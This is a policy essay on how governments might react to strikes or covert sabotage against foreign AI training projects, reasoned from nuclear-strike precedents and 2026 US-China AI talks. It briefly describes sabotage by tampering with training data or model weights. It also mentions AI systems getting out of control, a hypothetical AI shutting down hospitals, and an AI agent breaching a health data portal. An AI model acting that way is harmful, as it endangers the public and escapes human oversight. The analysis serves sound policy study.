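No government has openly attacked another country's AI project to stop it. Published work on such attacks mostly covers whether rivals would carry them out and whether the threat would deter anyone. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability of war "low in absolute terms". They also think a state would be more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from getting one. If so, the most likely attacker is the country that leads in AI. At present that is the United States, which holds a veto on the UN Security Council and protects dozens of other governments.

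Predictions of how other states would react to a strike on AI computing are inferences from the nine strikes on nuclear programs since 1980, and any odds given are rough judgements. Reactions to those strikes seemed to depend on whether the reacting government relied on the attacker, whether the attacker admitted the strike, how well the target had kept its agreements, whom the fighting harmed and whether a war was already under way. All of these factors could matter for AI too, but some would work differently.

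### Where the nuclear comparison fails

No treaty limits AI computing as the NPT limits nuclear weapons. In 1981 Iraq could point out that it had joined the NPT and admitted inspectors, and in 2025 governments that did not want to criticise Israel could point to Iran's breaches. A company that trains a very powerful AI today breaches no such treaty, so governments reluctant to criticise an attacker would have less to point to. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that existing international law already obliges states to regulate AI that could cause a catastrophe, partly because they must protect the right to life. Even if that is right, a state's failure to regulate would give others grounds to complain but not to bomb it, as was true of the IAEA's finding against Iran.

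AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA, which could weigh Iran's enriched uranium, and it is unclear what an AI inspector would measure. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr sees "no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack". An attacker would therefore have to ask other governments to trust its own intelligence. The IAEA's case against Syria lost some votes on its Board in 2011 because it relied on foreign intelligence, even though inspectors had found uranium at the site. Governments would surely be more sceptical of a claim that a company was six months from superintelligence.

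The main hosts of AI computing are also much stronger than any country attacked in the nuclear cases. Iraq, Syria and Iran had neither a Security Council veto nor nuclear weapons. The United States and China have both, and they host about nine-tenths of the AI supercomputing that researchers could identify in 2025. None of the nuclear strikes hit a country that most governments needed more than they needed the attacker. The closest comparison is from March 2026, when the Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours in resolution 2817. Nearly 140 states co-sponsored the resolution, which suggests that a victim's ties to other states can affect their reaction as much as an attacker's ties can.

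Data centres serve ordinary commerce. A fire at a French data centre in 2021 took down more than 3.6 million web pages, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), and some banks in the UAE reported outages after the drone strikes of March 2026. A strike on computing could therefore harm many countries outside the dispute.

But housing military and civilian users in the same building also gives attackers an argument they rarely had against reactors. A lawyer told The Intercept (2026) that under the dominant legal view, once a data centre contributes effectively to military action, the whole building can become a lawful target. He added that a military might itself face legal objections if putting its systems in a shared cloud made a strike on civilians more likely. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), also raises the question of whether the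 technicians could lose their protection as civilians. These arguments concern what a state may hit once it is lawfully at war, and an attacker in peacetime would still have to justify going to war.

### An open strike after a broken agreement

Suppose a treaty like MIRI's draft is in force, one country has exceeded its limit on training runs, and another bombs the data centre and openly acknowledges it. The nearest precedent is Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025. Israel acknowledged that attack at once, and it followed a formal finding that Iran had breached its nuclear obligations.

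Governments would probably split as they have over strikes on nuclear programs. Dozens would condemn the strike or call it unlawful, while the attacker's allies would talk about the limit the target had broken. If the attacker or a close ally held a veto, the Security Council would adopt nothing, and the attacker would face no serious penalty. The chance of this outcome is perhaps three in four.

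Under the MIRI draft, members promise in advance not to treat a measured strike as a provocation. Some would presumably keep that promise, but the nuclear cases give reason for doubt. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria all voted for the IAEA's 1990 resolution against attacks on safeguarded nuclear sites, yet four months later they had troops in the coalition that bombed one at Tuwaitha. The Security Council had authorised the war, which gave them a justification, but their interest in defeating Iraq counted for more than the resolution. A government that had promised to tolerate strikes on AI projects could abandon its promise just as easily if the target were a friendly state.

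A government that never joined the treaty would not have accepted its limit, so it would see a strike on its territory as an unprovoked attack, and friendly governments would probably describe it that way. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that deterrence by sabotage works only if the main parties already believe in it.

A finding by inspectors would probably influence governments more than the promise would. Under the draft, inspectors have physical access to the chips, at least at first, so they could establish that a training run had passed 10²⁴ operations. Governments reluctant to criticise the attacker could then criticise the target instead. But if inspectors had found nothing wrong, the attacker would be in Israel's position in 1981, when even its closest ally voted to condemn it. A treaty would make reactions easier to predict, but milder only if inspectors had confirmed the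 attacker's accusation.

Even a confirmed breach would show only that the country had broken its commitment. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI. Their limit is deliberately cautious, so it is a poor measure of how near the danger is. Sierra Leone, or any other government that asks whether an attack was imminent, could accept all the inspectors' findings and still call the strike unlawful.

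This prediction's weakest premise is that the target would be a country like Iran, with no protector willing to fight for it. Most of the facilities worth striking are in the United States and China. If one of them bombed the other, many governments would care more about stopping a war between nuclear powers than about who had broken the agreement. Calls for restraint might then far outnumber condemnations, and what governments said about the strikes on Osirak and Natanz would be a poor guide.

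### Sabotage that nobody admits

Bombing is the crudest way to stop an AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how an intelligence agency might instead bribe or blackmail insiders to tamper with the training data or the model's weights (the numbers it learns during training). Hackers could also quietly degrade the training process so that the finished AI performs poorly, and the company might well blame its own engineers.

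If an AI training run were sabotaged and both the saboteur and the victim kept quiet, other governments would almost certainly say nothing, with a probability of perhaps 90%. Hardly anyone objected when Israel bombed Syria's al-Kibar reactor in 2007, even though its aircraft had crossed a border and destroyed a building that satellites could photograph. Sabotage of a training run would leave no visible damage.

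Other governments might stay silent about a cyberattack even after it became public. Security researchers publicly analyzed the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges in 2010, and Iran admitted that some of its machines had been affected. Many lawyers think Stuxnet was a use of force, but the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* notes that no state has ever said so. It also says that most cyber sabotage would probably fall short of a use of force, in which case governments need not ask whether it was self-defence and can treat it as routine intelligence work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also lists American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear program as a precedent, but the precedents it lists are evidence that states sabotage their rivals, not that other states approve.

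This quiet could be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised it. Other governments would not know about the dispute, so they could not mediate it or warn either side that it was misreading the other.

However, the victim probably could not keep the strike secret, and the prediction depends on that secrecy more than on anything else. Bashar al-Assad controlled both the site at al-Kibar and the Syrian press. But companies own about four-fifths of the AI computing that researchers could identify, and their customers, investors and employees talk to reporters. Amazon confirmed the drone strikes on its buildings in the Gulf within about a day.

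Foreign governments may also comment publicly if the damage reaches them. Australia announced in 2026 that an AI agent from OpenAI had breached one of its health data portals, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The breach was apparently an accident, but Australia did not wait for OpenAI or Washington to explain it. A government whose networks were damaged in a sabotage operation might do the same. It would probably protest the damage to its networks but not the attack on the AI project, much as Turkey protested the Israeli flight in 2007 but not the bombing of al-Kibar.

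### The loss of most of the world's AI computing

The extreme case is burning all GPUs, an example Yudkowsky gave but has disowned. If the 2025 estimates are roughly right, destroying every AI supercomputer outside the United States would remove only about a quarter of total computing capacity. Anyone who wanted to disable most of it would have to attack American facilities, unless the US government shut down its own industry and attacked everyone else's.

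The attacker would probably use software. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A very capable AI might manage it, which is why Yudkowsky chose the example.

Once other governments knew who was responsible, a clear majority of UN members would condemn the attacker by name. The chance of this is perhaps 90%, about the same as the chance that they would stay silent over hidden sabotage. Nearly every government would have lost something in the strike, and such losses can change a government's position. In 2026 the Gulf monarchies turned against Iran when its missiles hit their territory, although they had condemned Israel's attack on Iran the year before.

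Dependence on the attacker would also restrain governments less than usual, because an attacker that had just destroyed most of the world's AI computing would have little access left to withhold. Until then, a country that rents AI from American companies has a new reason not to offend Washington, which can restrict access. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to keep Chinese companies from using them through data centres there, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The attacker's allies would still need its troops, which might keep a few of them from objecting.

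A private group would be in a worse position than a state, because it would have no veto and no allies to speak for it. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attacks of 11 September 2001 the next day, and recognised the right of self-defence in the same resolution. A group that disabled the world's AI could expect similar unanimous condemnation, and its members would face arrest almost anywhere. The state where they lived would be responsible for the attack only if it had directed or controlled them, or later adopted their act as its own. It would still have to act against them, and if it refused, other states might be prepared to use force on its territory.

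Injured governments would have better claims to compensation than to self-defence. A state that breaks international law owes full reparation, but how much it pays depends on whether others can force it to. Israel paid Iraq nothing for bombing the Osirak reactor, although the Security Council considered Iraq entitled to redress. Iraq paid about $52 billion for its 1990 invasion of Kuwait, after the Council held it liable for losses to foreign governments, citizens and companies. A UN commission took the money from Iraqi oil revenue over three decades. Compensation would be harder to collect from most states able to disable the world's computing than it was from Iraq, which had lost a war, had no veto and exported oil whose revenue the Council could take.

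The injured state would find it harder to justify using force in self-defence. Destroying data centres on its territory could well be an armed attack, but disabling them remotely is more doubtful, and states' silence over Stuxnet means there is little practice to go on. The injured state would also have to show that force was necessary, as the International Court of Justice required in *Oil Platforms*. Since bombing the attacker would not restore the destroyed chips, the government would need evidence that another attack was coming, for instance on the replacements.

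All of this assumes that governments would treat the loss of computing as a serious injury in itself, and the evidence for that is weak. No government appears to have condemned the attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf as a separate wrong, even after customers permanently lost data. Those attacks hit a few buildings rather than most of an industry, and there is no case of intermediate scale to show how much damage it takes before governments object.

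### A country that only rents

An imaginary country of ten million people has no AI data centres of its own. Its hospitals use rented AI models to help read scans, its tax office uses them to check returns, and its banks use them to spot fraud. The models all run on an American company's computers in a neighbouring country.

A country that rents AI computing would lose nothing if a foreign air force bombed a data centre it did not use, in a distant country that had broken an agreed limit. Its government would probably take the same position as whichever power it relied on. If the bombs hit the data centre it used, it could move to other sites within days, provided that it had kept copies of its data elsewhere. If secret sabotage spoiled the next version of the model it used, the government would complain to the company that provided the model, since it would have no reason to suspect a foreign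 government.

Destroying most of a country's AI computing would leave it with much larger problems. Doctors would have to read every scan unaided, and some would be out of practice. Banks would check payments more slowly or let more fraud through. The government could not simply rent computing elsewhere, because richer countries would be bidding for the same remaining chips.

The renting government's legal position would still be weak. The building stood in a neighbour's territory and belonged to an American company, so the neighbour and the United States would have the clearest claims. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice refused to let Belgium claim on behalf of Belgian shareholders for harm done to a Canadian company. The renting government would face a similar objection, since it lost a service under a contract. It would have a better case if the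 attack had also destroyed its own records.

The renting country could not claim self-defence for itself either, because nobody had attacked its territory. It could help its neighbour if the neighbour declared itself attacked and asked for help. In practice, the renting country would probably vote for a condemnation, join a demand for compensation and leave any further action to stronger states.

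The American chip rule of November 2026 limited the computing that Chinese companies could rent abroad. Although the rule destroyed nothing, China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. This suggests that a great power may well react sharply to losing rented computing, though a country of ten million people would have fewer countermeasures to threaten.

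### The case for a mild reaction

These predictions could be too pessimistic if the attacker has a good enough reason. Suppose an AI system has recently shut down hospitals in several countries, and records from the company that built it show that a more capable version is days from completion. Another state destroys the company's data centre at night, killing nobody, and publishes the records, which rival companies confirm are genuine. Governments that have just lived through the hospital shutdowns might feel mostly relief.

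Governments have excused attacks before. Few objected when the United States attacked Afghanistan in October 2001, because the country's rulers were sheltering the group behind the September attacks. In 2026 Belgium said the attack on Iran did not comply with the law but was justified. Mazarr expects a long series of serious AI incidents, some caused by systems that get out of control, and thinks the first could come within months. Each would make governments more willing to excuse drastic action.

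The argument is strong when the strike hits the project that caused the disaster, but much weaker when it hits a different project that might cause another. Fear led governments to tolerate the war in Afghanistan, but it was not enough to bring general support for the invasion of Iraq eighteen months later.

Shared fear of a weapon has not been enough to win support for a strike. Hardly any government wanted Iran to have a bomb, least of all the Gulf monarchies, but they still condemned Israel in June 2025 because they also feared a war. Governments agree even less about AI than they did about a nuclear Iran. Donald Trump has called AI "almost completely good" and opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. However, Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he also said he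 and Xi Jinping both wanted regulations. Researchers are divided too. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, so most put the chance lower.

It would be harder still to show that a strike had averted harm. Inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons program ten years after Osirak, and the IAEA confirmed Syria's reactor nineteen years after al-Kibar. By then governments had already taken their positions, and the Security Council never revised its own. If a strike does prevent a catastrophe, there is no catastrophe to point to, and the strike has usually destroyed part of the evidence. The evidence might survive slightly better after a strike on AI computing, because copies of a company's records can exist elsewhere. Other governments would still have to believe that the records were complete and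 that nothing short of bombing would have worked.

Other governments would be least likely to react mildly to a strike that destroyed most computing. Even a government that accepted the reason for the strike would have to explain the disruption of its own hospitals and banks to voters. To react mildly, it would have to believe, as Yudkowsky does, that everyone would probably have died otherwise.

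### Whether Washington and Beijing could agree on the danger

Other states would be more likely to tolerate a strike if someone other than the attacker had already declared the project dangerous. The obvious candidates are the United States and China, which host most of the computing. They held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and added the subject to their trade negotiations in September 2026. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the first AI dialogue within those negotiations had taken place in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

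The next day, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' versions, which are almost identical except that the Chinese text called it an AI dialogue. Trump had said beforehand he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), while Xi stressed keeping AI under human control.

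Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the incident channel could work, both governments would have to make their companies report serious incidents and then agree on how bad an incident must be before one tells the other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

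Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this point. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

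At the start of December, the two governments therefore had a forum for talks, an unfinished alert system and an unwritten understanding about military AI. None of these makes anyone responsible for judging whether a training project is dangerous. An alert would be sent only after something had gone wrong, but a government considering a preventive strike needs others to accept that something will go wrong. The IAEA bases its findings on visits, seals and samples, and neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to let the other do anything comparable in its data centres.

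The United States and China might agree more easily about a third party. If a private group or a smaller country were building a dangerous system, a joint American and Chinese statement would have great influence, because few governments would want to offend both. It would also arouse suspicion, since countries without advanced AI could fairly wonder whether the two leaders were preventing a disaster or keeping out a competitor. Even that much cooperation may be hard to achieve. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows.

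The United Nations has a broader body, a scientific panel of 40 experts that the General Assembly created in August 2025 to assess research on AI. Small states might trust its judgement more than a statement from the two leading powers. But it summarises evidence for governments only once a year. It cannot enter a data centre and is not set up to rule on a particular project in the days before an attack.

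Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each spread out and protect its own computing to make an attack less tempting. He admits that the two trust each other too little for promises alone to work. A public promise could still influence other governments if one side broke it, because they could point to the broken promise without having to assess secret evidence about an AI system or decide how close it was to disaster.
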